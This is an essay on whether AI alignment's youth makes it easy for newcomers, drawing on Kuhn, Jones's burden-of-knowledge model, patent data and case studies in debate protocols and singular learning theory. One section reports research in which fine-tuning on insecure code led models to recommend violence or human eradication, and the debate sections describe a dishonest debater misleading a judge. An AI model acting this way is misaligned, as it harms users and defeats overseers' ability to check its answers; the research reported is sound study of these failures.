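# How Much Newcomers to AI Alignment Must Learn, and Why the Field's Youth Does Not Settle It

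## The argument that a young field can be hard to enter

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. If someone asks a coding system to fix a program that fails its tests, an aligned system repairs the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests, which also makes the failures go away. The worry is much older than the research. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the modern concern back at least that far.

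A field called AI alignment took another half century to appear. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, credit the term "AI alignment problem" to a 2014 paper that Soares co-wrote on corrigibility (roughly, whether an AI system lets people correct it). In 2016, academics led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre on AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley. People who call alignment young mean the field, which is a little over ten years old, though the worry behind it is over sixty years old.

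The field's vocabulary is still unsettled. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) analysed 172 articles and concluded that researchers often use "value alignment" imprecisely. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes several things a system might be aligned with: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. Following an instruction can be a narrow technical matter, but whole societies disagree about values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a study of 94 alignment papers, urges scholars from more disciplines to join in before the field's norms become fixed.

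Young fields have a reputation for being easy on newcomers, and some alignment researchers have explicitly argued that youth makes their own field easy to enter. Neel Nanda, who used to work at the AI company Anthropic on mechanistic interpretability, the part of alignment that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs, created a software library called TransformerLens. It loads a language model such as GPT-2 and lets the user read and change the numbers inside it as it runs. The library's *Getting Started in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes "a very young and small field" with many open problems, and concludes that there are many easy problems left to solve and that the field is easy to enter. It adds that when something obvious hasn't been done yet, the reason is usually that there aren't enough people.

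This early statement dates from about 2023, since the notes to release 1.6.1 of TransformerLens contain the same sentences and list papers from that year's conferences. In the notes to the earlier release 1.3.0, the developers mention the young field and the open problems and ask for help, but they do not claim that the bar for entry is low. They added that claim later. Nanda wrote a newer guide for newcomers in 2025. The early optimism went beyond one library. A member of the winter 2022 cohort of a training programme for alignment researchers, writing as StefanHex, offered to bring readers up to speed on practical interpretability work in a single weekend.

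The belief that beginnings are easy has better support in Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) than in a few encouraging web pages. The book uses "paradigm" for an achievement that everyone in a science recognises and that for a time supplies its practitioners with model problems and solutions. Before a science has a paradigm, its practitioners cannot take any common body of belief for granted. In optics before Newton, for example, some held that light was particles coming off bodies, others that it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others that the eye itself sent something out. Each writer, in Kuhn's words, "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations".

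A newcomer to a young field has little to catch up on. The field has no textbook because its practitioners have not agreed on anything to put in one, and writers choose their own experiments from whatever is readily available. Their books are for anyone interested in the subject, as Franklin's on electricity was. Once electricians accepted Franklin's theory, researchers began where the textbook left off and wrote short articles for colleagues who already knew the theory. Before the end of the eighteenth century, a layman needed help to follow them. On this reading, the amount to learn grows as a field matures, and a newcomer to a field near its beginning should have very little to learn.

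Kuhn's early periods of a science were easy to join but slow to produce results. Without a paradigm, researchers cannot tell which facts matter, so their fact-gathering is close to random and leads, he thought, to a "morass". He allowed that such periods can produce real discoveries. But electrical research became more effective after electricians agreed on a theory, which is also when the field became harder to enter.

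He also excluded some fields from the pattern, among them those "like biochemistry" that arose when mature specialties divided and recombined. Chemists and biologists had already laid the foundations of biochemistry. In his preface, he further qualified the pattern by calling his division into periods before and after a paradigm much too schematic, because something much like a paradigm already guided each of the early schools.

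*There is no royal road to alignment*, an essay by a philosopher of science, treats AI safety as a field still without a paradigm, which would make it comparable to optics before Newton. But a field without its own paradigm can still depend on disciplines that have one, and in that respect alignment may be more like biochemistry. If so, Kuhn's history gives no reason to expect that a newcomer has little to learn.

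### Untried ideas and required learning

People who expect a young field to be easy usually fail to separate two reasons. One is opportunity, meaning that many useful ideas remain untried because few people have had time to try them. The other is a light burden of knowledge, so a person has little to learn before they can add something new. The phrase "burden of knowledge" comes from the economist Benjamin Jones, who built a formal model of it. Either reason can hold without the other, as a toy calculation can show.

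Suppose a newcomer first learns for a while and then tries one idea a year until one works. Learning takes half a year in some fields and five years in others. Where many good ideas remain, one attempt in two succeeds, so the newcomer needs two attempts on average. Where few remain, one in ten succeeds and the average is ten attempts. The expected wait for a first useful result is the learning time plus the attempts:

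| | Little to learn first (half a year) | Much to learn first (five years) |
|---|---|---|
| **Many ideas untried (one in two works)** | 2.5 years | 7 years |
| **Few ideas untried (one in ten works)** | 10.5 years | 15 years |

The numbers are invented, but the mixed cases are familiar. The geometry of triangles has little to learn and few untried ideas, since a schoolchild can master the basics in a term and people have studied the subject for more than two thousand years. Research on a new kind of medical scanner, in the year hospitals first get it, has many untried ideas but requires a lot of learning. Hardly anyone has asked anything about the scanner's images yet, and asking sensible questions takes knowledge of both the physics of the machine and the medicine of the patient. The research has plenty of low-hanging fruit, but a beginner still needs seven years to learn enough to reach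 it.

A slow start is also hard to interpret from outside. Someone who only counts results could hardly tell a slow start of seven years from one of ten and a half, but better teaching would shorten the seven-year start considerably and barely affect the longer one.

TransformerLens's developers inferred from the field's youth and size both that it has many untried ideas and that the bar for entry is low. The first conclusion more or less follows, but the low bar must have another cause, and Nanda's advice to beginners suggests what it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, which he wrote for a weekend hackathon, again calls the field young and full of low-hanging fruit. But when he explains why the bar can be much lower than elsewhere in alignment, he points to an online notebook, a smallish model that someone else has trained and code that a beginner can copy from a demonstration.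 These are facts about the available tools, which could be good in an old field or poor in a new one.

He also describes the bar as "still far from zero". He recommends that beginners write a version of GPT-2 from scratch to understand the transformer (the design behind modern language models), and that they learn to handle the large arrays of numbers on which such models run. Some projects need much less. A person can read the passages of text that most strongly activate one neuron in a model, and guess what the neuron responds to, without really understanding transformers. Projects on tiny toy models also start from a lower bar, but he warns that it is easy to find something striking that has no relevance to real models, and that a well-founded project takes a lot more skill.

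A young field can be harder to enter because it has fewer teaching materials, whereas a beginner in organic chemistry can choose from many textbooks. In *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda half apologises for linking mostly to his own materials, explaining that few people make any in such a young and small field.

### The argument in four premises

A newcomer to a field must learn both the results and methods its researchers have produced (*O*) and the knowledge its problems require from older disciplines (*I*). The total burden is roughly *I* + *O*. A field's youth implies that *O* is small, but it doesn't limit *I*. A field in its first year has almost no knowledge of its own, yet its problems may already require a century's worth of knowledge from elsewhere.

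Some sensible advice to beginners applies only to the field's own literature. *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* lists first the belief that one must be up to date on the literature before offering ideas, and suggests that many people find certain new ideas more easily before they have read everything. That may well be true of a literature this young, but it would be odd advice about linear algebra for someone who wants to work on neural networks.

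The argument that alignment can be young and still hard to enter runs as follows.

1. Early work in a field is easy partly because a person has little to learn before doing it.
2. What a person has to learn depends on the knowledge that the field's problems call for, wherever that knowledge comes from.
3. Alignment's problems call for knowledge from several mature disciplines.
4. A person who contributes to alignment must personally hold much of that knowledge.

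Newcomers to alignment therefore face a heavy burden of knowledge from the start, and the field's youth alone does not predict an early period in which they can contribute soon and results come easily.

According to premise 1, young fields are easy to enter partly because good ideas remain untried and partly because there is little to learn. If untried ideas were the only reason, alignment could be easy to enter however much newcomers had to learn, but a heavy burden would rule that out if the only reason were having little to learn. Because both matter, the conclusion is only that youth *alone* does not predict how easy a field is to enter. Someone who also knows how many of alignment's good ideas remain untried can make a better guess.

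As a statement about problems, Premise 2 is nearly a truism, because a proof that needs probability theory needs it however old the field is. People still forget this when they judge a subject's difficulty by its age. The premise leaves one real dispute open, which is whether a person must learn a piece of knowledge in full or can rely on a summary, or on software that has the knowledge built in. Someone who copies code from Nanda's demonstrations, for example, uses a good deal of mathematics without having learned it.

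Premise 3 is a factual claim, and the people who fund alignment research broadly share it. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025. According to the government's page for *The Alignment Project*, progress "won't come from one discipline alone", and the contributing fields include cognitive science, learning theory and information theory. Many proposals for training safe AI rely on people, or on weaker AI systems, to supervise more capable ones. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* presents the mathematics of how hard problems are to compute as a way to assess when such supervision leads to good outcomes. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* makes a similar case for studying incentives, since an AI agent may act strategically. But a funder seeking applicants has a strong reason to name many disciplines,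 so its list is good evidence of which ones could help and weaker evidence that alignment research needs them.

Premise 4 is the most open to objection, since a field may need a body of knowledge that no single member has. UK AISI seems to be recruiting on this basis. Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, told a forum of mathematicians and programmers that the institute wanted more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification to work on safety, including people who had not worked on it before. The recruiters evidently expect someone with one of these specialities to be useful, perhaps beside colleagues who have the others. Such a recruit may need little time before doing useful research, having already spent years studying in another department. The conclusion therefore applies most directly to a student who starts with none of the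 relevant disciplines, and the argument needs to show that even a specialist must learn a good part of what the others know.

This argument does not imply that alignment is unsolvable, since a problem that takes ten years of study to approach may still have a good solution. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* does argue that alignment is unsolvable, but on the basis of other difficulties, such as defining what AI systems should be aligned with and guaranteeing that they stay aligned. Those difficulties would remain even if every researcher had mastered the relevant material.

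The argument also doesn't show whether alignment has progressed slowly. A heavy burden delays each person's first contribution, but the field's pace also depends on how many people join, what they already know and how many good ideas are left to find. Alignment could move fast if it drew in mathematicians and physicists trained elsewhere and half of their first attempts succeeded, even if a student starting from nothing still needed years of study.

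## Jones's model of the burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones's model is a useful test of premise 2, that what a person has to learn depends on the field's problems. Jones treats the amount of knowledge beneath a field as a number and works out how long people would study, how far they would specialise and how many would join. He wrote *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009) to explain why rich countries hired ever more researchers during the twentieth century without faster productivity growth.

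Jones starts from the fact that inventors aren't born knowing what earlier inventors found out. As knowledge accumulates, each generation must study for longer or learn a smaller part of it, and people who know a smaller part need colleagues who know the rest. In his example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip design. Federico Faggin knew how, and he was probably the only person in the world who did.

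The model supports only part of premise 2. Knowledge from older disciplines counts in full, but people who enter a field that requires more knowledge learn a smaller share of it and work in larger teams instead of studying for longer.

### How the model works

The economy in the model has a fixed number of areas of application, such as airplanes and drugs. Inventions in each area draw on foundational knowledge, such as fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science for airplanes, and immunology, protein synthesis and bioinformatics for drugs. Jones pictures each area's knowledge arranged around its own circle. The amount of knowledge on the circle is the area's depth, *D*. If alignment were an area of application, its circle might hold deep learning, parts of mathematics and philosophy, and computer security.

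Someone who wants to become an inventor chooses an area, a starting point on its circle and how far round the circle to learn from there. The share they learn is their breadth, *b*, so the amount of knowledge they acquire is *b* times *D*. The cost of learning it is

*E* = (*bD*)^ε

where ε is a positive number that sets how steeply the cost climbs. If ε is 1, learning twice as much costs twice as much. Breadth can be more than 1, which would mean that a person goes over the same material again and understands it better.

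Once they have finished learning, inventors begin to have ideas. Leaving out a factor for the general state of technology, which is the same in every area, each person has ideas at the rate

*Q* × *L*^(−σ) × *b*^β

*Q* is the area's opportunity, and *L* is the number of other people who have specialised at the same point on the circle. These people partly duplicate each other's work, so each has fewer new ideas as *L* grows. The strength of this effect is set by σ, a number between 0 and 1. The last term makes people with broader knowledge more inventive, since they have more facts and methods to combine, and β sets the strength of that effect.

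Carrying out an idea takes every kind of knowledge on the circle. A person who knows the whole circle can work alone, but a person who knows a quarter of it needs three colleagues who between them know the rest. In general, a person who knows a fraction *b* of the circle needs a team of 1/*b* people, rounded up to a whole number. Jones assumes that putting the team together costs nothing and that the person who had the idea keeps all the proceeds.

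In Jones's model, an area's depth depends on a constant specific to that area and on the productivity of the whole economy. Jones suggests that the constant might be large for airplanes and small for amusement devices. Productivity deepens every area together as technology advances. Depth does not depend on when people began working in the area, so a new area could be as deep as airplanes if its problems draw on as much existing knowledge.

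This agrees with premise 2 but is not evidence for it, because Jones assumed the premise. All the areas in his model exist from the start, and nobody founds a new one. The model is useful for working out what would follow if premise 2 were true.

### Two areas and four years of study

People in the model choose their breadth by weighing extra ideas against extra study. The idea rate and the cost of learning are simple powers of breadth, with exponents β and ε respectively, so at the best choice the cost of learning is always a fixed fraction of the income left after paying for it. That fraction is β/(ε − β), which makes sense only if β is smaller than ε.

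People also choose which area to enter, or whether to become an inventor at all. If drugs paid better than airplanes over a lifetime, more people would go into drugs, and the crowding would lower each person's income there until the two areas paid the same. When people earn the same and spend the same fraction of their income on learning, they spend the same amount on it, so people in deep and shallow areas study for equally long.

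Suppose area A rests on one discipline that takes four years to learn, and area B rests on four such disciplines, so its depth is 16. Let ε be 1, so that the cost of learning equals the number of years, and let β and σ both be 0.5. The two areas have the same opportunity, and people in both study for four years.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| **Depth (years needed to learn everything)** | 4 | 16 |
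| **Years each person studies** | 4 | 4 |
| **Breadth (share of the circle each person learns)** | 1 | 1/4 |
| **People in a team** | 1 | 4 |
| **Researchers, for every 100 in area A** | 100 | 25 |

The last row follows from the requirement that both areas pay the same. Someone in B knows a quarter of the circle, and since the square root of a quarter is a half, they have half as many ideas as they would if they knew all of it. But B has a quarter as many researchers, and the reduced crowding doubles each person's ideas, exactly offsetting the loss.

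If area B had as many researchers as area A, each person's best choice would be to study for only one year. They would know one sixteenth of the circle and, after paying for their studies, earn a quarter of what people in A earned. People would then leave for A, which would make each year of work in B more rewarding and further study worthwhile again. This movement between areas brings study in B back up to four years. Depth alone makes each part of the circle take longer to learn, so people choose to learn less of it.

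Opportunity affects the headcount but not the other rows. If ideas came twice as easily in B as in A, B would attract as many researchers as A, and they would still study for four years, know a quarter of the circle and work in fours. This helps distinguish a heavy burden of knowledge from a shortage of good ideas. In the model, a shortage of good ideas reduces the number of researchers but does not make them narrower or their teams larger, so narrow experts and large teams are signs of depth.

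### Evidence from patents

Jones compared these predictions with about 2.1 million patents that the United States granted between 1975 and 1999. He measured team size by counting the inventors listed on each patent. He took a person's age at their first patent as a sign of when their education ended, and found birth dates by looking inventors up on a website of public records.

Among inventors who first appeared on a patent between the ages of 23 and 33, the mean age was about 29 in 31 of the 36 technological categories. The 31 included nuclear technology and X-rays as well as furniture. Team size varied much more. The average patent listed 1.41 inventors for amusement devices and 2.91 for drugs. Yet first-time inventors of drugs were, on average, less than a year older than those of amusement devices.

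He also roughly estimated how much knowledge each patent builds on by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. When this count was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between patents), first-time inventors were at most 0.1 years older, or about five weeks. Even this small link disappeared when he accounted for how many patents the inventor had cited directly.

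The same increase was associated with larger teams. On an average team of two, his estimates imply about 0.15 more inventors for a patent of average depth, and about one more for patents with very large trees. He checked whether large teams cite more, which would have produced the pattern regardless of depth, and found that they tend to cite less.

To measure specialisation, Jones looked at how often people who invented alone changed fields between one patent and the next. Those whose first patent had a larger citation tree changed less often, as the model predicts. But the difference was only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points, and more than half of the solo inventors overall changed fields. This is weak evidence that deeper knowledge makes people narrower, partly because changing fields is an indirect measure of what a person knows.

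Jones's results on age call for more caution than his results on team size. His data on inventors began in 1975, so a fifty-year-old who seemed new might have held earlier patents. He therefore studied only inventors aged 23 to 33, but an average taken within that range can't vary much. When he moved the window to 25–35, the average rose from 29.3 to 31.0, and when he moved it to 21–31, it fell to 27.7. The figure of 29 therefore depends heavily on the window. A category with older beginners would still tend to have a higher average, but the window would hide much of the difference.

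If people in some fields often begin at 45 because there is so much to learn, Jones's averages would not include them. *Invention and the Life Course* (Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman, 2021) collected ages for about 1.5 million inventors and found that most people with several patents got their first in their late twenties or early thirties, but a significant number began in their forties or later. *The age of invention*, Brandeis University's account of research by Lachman, who works there, puts the share of first-time filers over fifty at 22 percent.

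Jones's data on birth dates also cover only 7.5 percent of American inventors. Nearly all the inventors covered had kept the rights to an invention, whereas most inventors sign the rights over to an employer. He found that adjusting for this made little difference to the results on age.

Training time looks less uniform across fields in academic data than in patent data. According to Council of Graduate Schools (2010), people who received American doctorates in 2007–08 had taken a median of 6.7 years since starting graduate school in the physical sciences and engineering, and 12.7 years in education. These are elapsed years, which may include years a student spent mostly on something else. The gap still counts against the claim that training takes equally long in every field, but it gives little support to the idea that depth lengthens training, since it would be odd to say that education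 rests on nearly twice as much knowledge as physics.

The result on team size is the strongest of these, because it uses almost all the patents and holds both within and between technological categories. Jones also found that, over time, first-time inventors were getting older, inventors were specializing more and teams were growing. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) estimates that teams in six research fields grew by another 37.3 percent between 2010 and 2022, but Kaltenberg and colleagues found that age at first patent fell in the most recent decade they studied.

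### What the model implies for alignment

If alignment resembles area B, the argument from the four premises needs a change. Premise 2 assumes that each person must learn the knowledge a field builds on. In the model, the field's researchers must know it collectively, and each person decides how much of it to learn. A large body of such knowledge should then lead to narrower experts, larger teams and, if opportunity is no greater than elsewhere, fewer entrants, but not to older beginners.

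In Jones's model, alignment could draw on several mature disciplines even if its researchers published their first papers at the same age as other machine-learning researchers. A later start would not prove that it does, because other things in the model can also lengthen training.

A large number of entrants would not refute it either. If the field has a lot of low-hanging fruit, as the developers of TransformerLens say, we should expect that to attract people. In the example, twice the opportunity was enough to make up for three extra disciplines to learn.

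The burden of knowledge affects newcomers to area B even though they study for no longer than newcomers to area A. After four years, someone in area A can carry out an idea alone, while someone in area B has half as many ideas at the same level of crowding and needs three other people to carry out any of them. Whether that makes the field hard to enter depends on how easy it is to find those three people, so the model's assumptions matter here.

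### Where alignment may not fit the model

People in the model move between careers until no move would raise their lifetime income. But someone might accept lower pay to work on alignment because they think it matters. Suppose people in area B would normally earn, after paying for their education, the equivalent of four years' study costs, and would give up one year's worth to work there. More people would then join, about 33 for every 100 in area A instead of 25. Because of the crowding, each would study for only three years, know three sixteenths of the circle and need a team of six. A sense of mission would therefore make researchers in a deep field even narrower, and they would start work sooner.

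A shortage of jobs would have the opposite effect. If funders paid for only half as many researchers in B as would otherwise join, those who got in would face less crowding, and extra learning would bring them more ideas. They would study for eight years, learn half the circle and work in pairs. Beginners in a deep field can therefore be older than those elsewhere, but in this case the cause is the limited number of jobs. To use the model to interpret the ages of alignment researchers, one would first need to know whether the field has more good applicants than jobs.

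The model also assumes that every idea in an area requires the whole circle, which seems a poor description of alignment. Guessing what a single neuron responds to, for example, takes hardly any philosophy or computer security. In an earlier version of the paper, Jones (2005) let some ideas require only a small part of the circle, so that a narrow expert could carry them out alone. If half the ideas in area B required only the discipline of the person who had them, and the other half required all four disciplines, the average team would have 2.5 people instead of four.

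In that version, teams still grow as people specialise, as long as their ideas don't narrow along with their expertise. Someone who knows only deep learning may mostly have ideas that need only deep learning. If so, having a lot to learn could leave alignment with small teams of narrow specialists, each working on the part of the problem that suits them. Such a field would be hard to distinguish from one with little to learn, except by looking for important questions that nobody was working on because they fell between disciplines.

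It may also be a mistake to treat alignment as one area. Mechanistic interpretability might have a fairly small circle of its own, mostly deep learning and linear algebra, while work on defending AI systems against attackers has a different one. A person choosing between them would care about the depth of the one they chose, and not much about the length of the list for alignment as a whole. Premise 3 therefore needs checking separately for each line of research.

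The model also lacks a minimum amount to learn. With the example's numbers, a person who knows one sixteenth of the circle has a quarter as many ideas as a person who knows all of it, in equally crowded conditions. In practice, someone who knows very little may have no useful ideas. If a researcher in a deep field had to learn a certain amount about every discipline before their own discipline became useful, depth would lengthen training after all. The argument's fourth premise is roughly this claim about alignment.

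The model leaves out the time and trouble that specialists from different disciplines need to work together. Jones acknowledges that when teams are hard to assemble, people gain from studying longer, because they then need fewer colleagues. They also gain from it if teammates share the proceeds of an idea and those with broader knowledge can claim a larger share. He expects that deeper areas would still have narrower experts and larger teams under many such arrangements. But the years of study would no longer have to be equal across areas, so the prediction about beginners' ages would no longer follow.

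Jones's economy also has no beginning, which matters a lot for a field as young as alignment. He proves that every part of every circle always has someone who knows it, because the first person to fill a gap would have no competitors and could earn an enormous income. This is plausible for a long-established economy where people can see the gaps, but in a new field the gaps may stay open for years.

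Suppose newcomers to area B each learn one of its four disciplines, and choose without knowing what the others have chosen. On average, a little more than eight people would have to join to cover every discipline, and until then nobody could carry out an idea that needed all four. In area A, the first person to join could start work. A young field that inherits a lot of knowledge could therefore start slowly even if every newcomer arrived fully trained, and longer training would be an inefficient way to fix this. Recruiting someone who already knows the missing discipline would help at once, which is a good argument for UK AISI's attempts to recruit specialists who have never worked on safety.

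Finally, an inventor has to convince an examiner that an invention is new to get a patent, but anyone can put an alignment essay or code online, so a person's first post may come long before they can do useful research. Even for patents, Kaltenberg and colleagues suggest that larger teams may have made it easier for young inventors to be named early, which might be one reason why age at first patent has fallen. In a deep field, where teams are larger, a beginner could appear on a paper at 24 after contributing a small part of it.

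Team size would be a better measure, but authorship customs differ between disciplines, so comparing alignment papers with philosophy papers would be a poor measure of depth. It would be more informative to compare alignment papers with other machine-learning papers from the same conferences, counting both the authors and the disciplines in which they trained. If alignment does require more prior knowledge, its papers should have more authors from more disciplines. If the papers look alike, either alignment requires less prior knowledge than the list of disciplines suggests or its researchers are choosing questions they are already trained to answer.

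## What alignment takes from deep learning, mathematics, philosophy and security

Premise 3 is that alignment's problems call for knowledge from several mature disciplines. One way to test it is to take one research problem from each discipline and ask which older ideas a researcher needs to avoid mistakes and which are only useful.

### Deep learning: a side effect of training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of insecure code. When they then asked it about subjects unrelated to programming, it sometimes recommended violence or argued for eradicating humanity. They named the effect emergent misalignment, and according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) they found it by accident. The effect matters because companies often fine-tune finished models, which means giving them extra training for a narrow job.

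In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how common the effect is by fine-tuning twelve openly available models on 5,400 pieces of insecure code. The largest model had 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They used LoRA, which freezes a model and trains a much smaller set of added numbers, and for each model they chose a learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves those numbers. One pass through the code took 43 steps, and they saved a copy of the model, or checkpoint, every five steps. They trained each model twice, with different seeds for the random choices in training, and each time they also trained a matching copy on secure code as a control. Each copy then completed 240 sentences three times, and another AI system scored the completions for alignment.

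Only two of the twelve models became misaligned with both seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. A simpler experiment would have given different answers. Fine-tuning on secure code can also lower a model's scores, so without that control Schreiber and Goldstein would have blamed insecure code for the effects of fine-tuning itself. Misalignment in Llama-3.1-70B was statistically significant with only one of the two seeds, so with a single seed they might have reported either that the model becomes misaligned or that it doesn't. If they had tested only the finished models, they would have missed their most practical finding, that stopping training early often avoids misalignment. Where misalignment appeared, the models had already learned 93 percent of the task, on average.

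The rate of misaligned answers also depends on the choice of questions. It was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6 percent on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

Some experimental mistakes are hard to foresee. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign it, and it then resisted becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the realigned model misaligned again. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add that results depend on which AI system scores the answers and on the cutoff score for misalignment, and that a model that has only become less capable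 can look malicious.

Readers need some of this knowledge as well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss, which is the model's error on its training examples. This result and the finding about stopping early may both be right, though they seem to conflict, because Schreiber and Goldstein measured skill at the task, and loss can keep falling after skill has levelled off. Schreiber and Goldstein's results also depend on the task. When they fine-tuned twelve models on reckless medical advice, all twelve became misaligned, and no stopping point avoided this while keeping 90 percent of the skill.

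Such a study requires an understanding of loss, learning rates, checkpoints and seeds, together with controls and significance tests. Introductory courses in deep learning and statistics cover most of this, though probably not the pitfall with answer lengths. Knowing how a transformer works inside helps, but Schreiber and Goldstein did not need to look inside one. Statistical controls are much older than AI, while LoRA dates only from 2021.

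### Mathematics: judging answers that are too hard to check

It is hard to train a model well if people can't tell which of its answers are good. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. If the question is where to go on holiday, one system might suggest Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to know enough to settle the point where the argument stops, not everything about both places.

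To work out how far this could extend a judge's abilities, they borrowed from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replaced the judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the program can answer the questions in a class called P. If an AI system proposes answers and the program only checks them, the pair can answer the questions in NP, whose solutions are easy to check, as a completed sudoku is. If a second system attacks the answer, the three can answer questions of the form "is there an *x* such that, for every reply *y*, the judge still agrees?" Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the questions they can answer.

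If the number of rounds may grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is a few lines long because, by a textbook theorem, every PSPACE problem can be written as a chain of alternating "there exists" and "for all" steps, which match the debaters' alternating turns.

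Counting primes shows how debate works. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose a debater, Alice, claims there are 26. She must also state how many are below 50. If she truthfully answers 15, her total implies 11 in the upper half, which has only ten, so her opponent Bob points to that half. They keep halving the range until, after about seven rounds, one number remains and the judge checks whether it is prime. For numbers up to a trillion, about 40 rounds are enough.

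Irving and colleagues called these arguments only analogies, and left it to experiments to find out whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The theory also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, but the debaters must write out their whole argument.

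Without that, an honest debater can lose to a trick. Suppose *x* is the product of two very large primes and Alice claims that *x* is prime. A fast test from the 1970s shows both debaters that she is wrong. She divides the numbers below *x* into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of *x*. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor *x*, and RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can factor such numbers quickly. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem and have also seen it in experiments.

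In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) made Bob's job easier by having him estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of finding the false one. Alice picks a subclaim and states whether his estimate is too high or too low, and they keep dividing that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge. If she gets the direction right, her reward grows with the size of his error. Suppose she makes ten subclaims and neither of them knows which is false. Bob can give each a one in ten chance of being false. The one she picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only a tenth. If she does the same in the next round, it is off by only a hundredth.

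They proved that Bob, with not much more computing than Alice, can always find estimates that she can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. The computing he needs includes a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each round needs to divide an argument into only a few subclaims.

An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if its conclusion changes with probability at most *ρ*ε whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose eight out of twelve studies show that a drug works, and two of those eight, chosen at random, turn out to show the opposite. Each of the eight had a one in four chance of being reversed, but the majority always disappears, so *ρ* is 4. A ten-step proof is less stable. If exactly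 one step, chosen at random, is wrong, each step has a one in ten chance of being wrong but the proof always fails, so *ρ* is 10. For an argument *d* levels deep, an honest Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1). At five levels this is about 1/4,000 if *ρ* is 4 and one millionth if *ρ* is 10.

This definition is easy to get wrong. An earlier version of the paper used the conditional probability that a subclaim is wrong given the answers to the others. In the ten-step proof, someone who knows that nine steps are right can be certain that the tenth is wrong, so a small limit on conditional probabilities rules this case out, even though it is the kind of case that makes an argument fragile. This mistake caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the current co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed.

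Following the 2018 debate proposal takes little more than an undergraduate course in complexity theory. Designing a protocol takes research-level knowledge of the subject and some game theory and optimisation. Ashok Chandra and colleagues studied similar contests between opponents with unlimited computing power in 1981, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites results from 1977, 1991 and 2002. Someone who wants to test debate on human judges could skip much of this, including the proofs, but would need to know about obfuscated arguments.

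### Singular learning theory

Some alignment researchers use much harder mathematics. Two networks can fit their training data equally well by different methods and then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, is an attempt to explain which method a learner will favour.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1, whose error is *a*²*b*². The error is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the perfect settings form a cross. If the error were *a*² + *b*², the only perfect setting would be at the centre. The error is below 0.0001 for about 5.6 percent of possible settings in the first case and about 0.008 percent in the second, so nearly perfect settings are about 700 times as common in the first.

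As the permitted error ε shrinks, the share of nearly perfect settings shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. λ is 1/2 for the cross and 1 for the single point. In a model with *d* parameters and one perfect setting, λ is *d*/2, so the parameter count is a good measure of complexity. In large neural networks, many settings do the same thing, so the parameter count can greatly overstate complexity. Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting by how well it explains the data, increasingly favours solutions with a small λ.

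*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) calls the machinery "mostly unnecessary" when λ is *d*/2. In other cases, λ equals what algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold, as *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) explains. Computing it exactly can require resolving singularities, a graduate-level technique that replaces points such as the centre of the cross with simpler shapes. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that this is always possible. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) uses the geometry directly to study computer programs.

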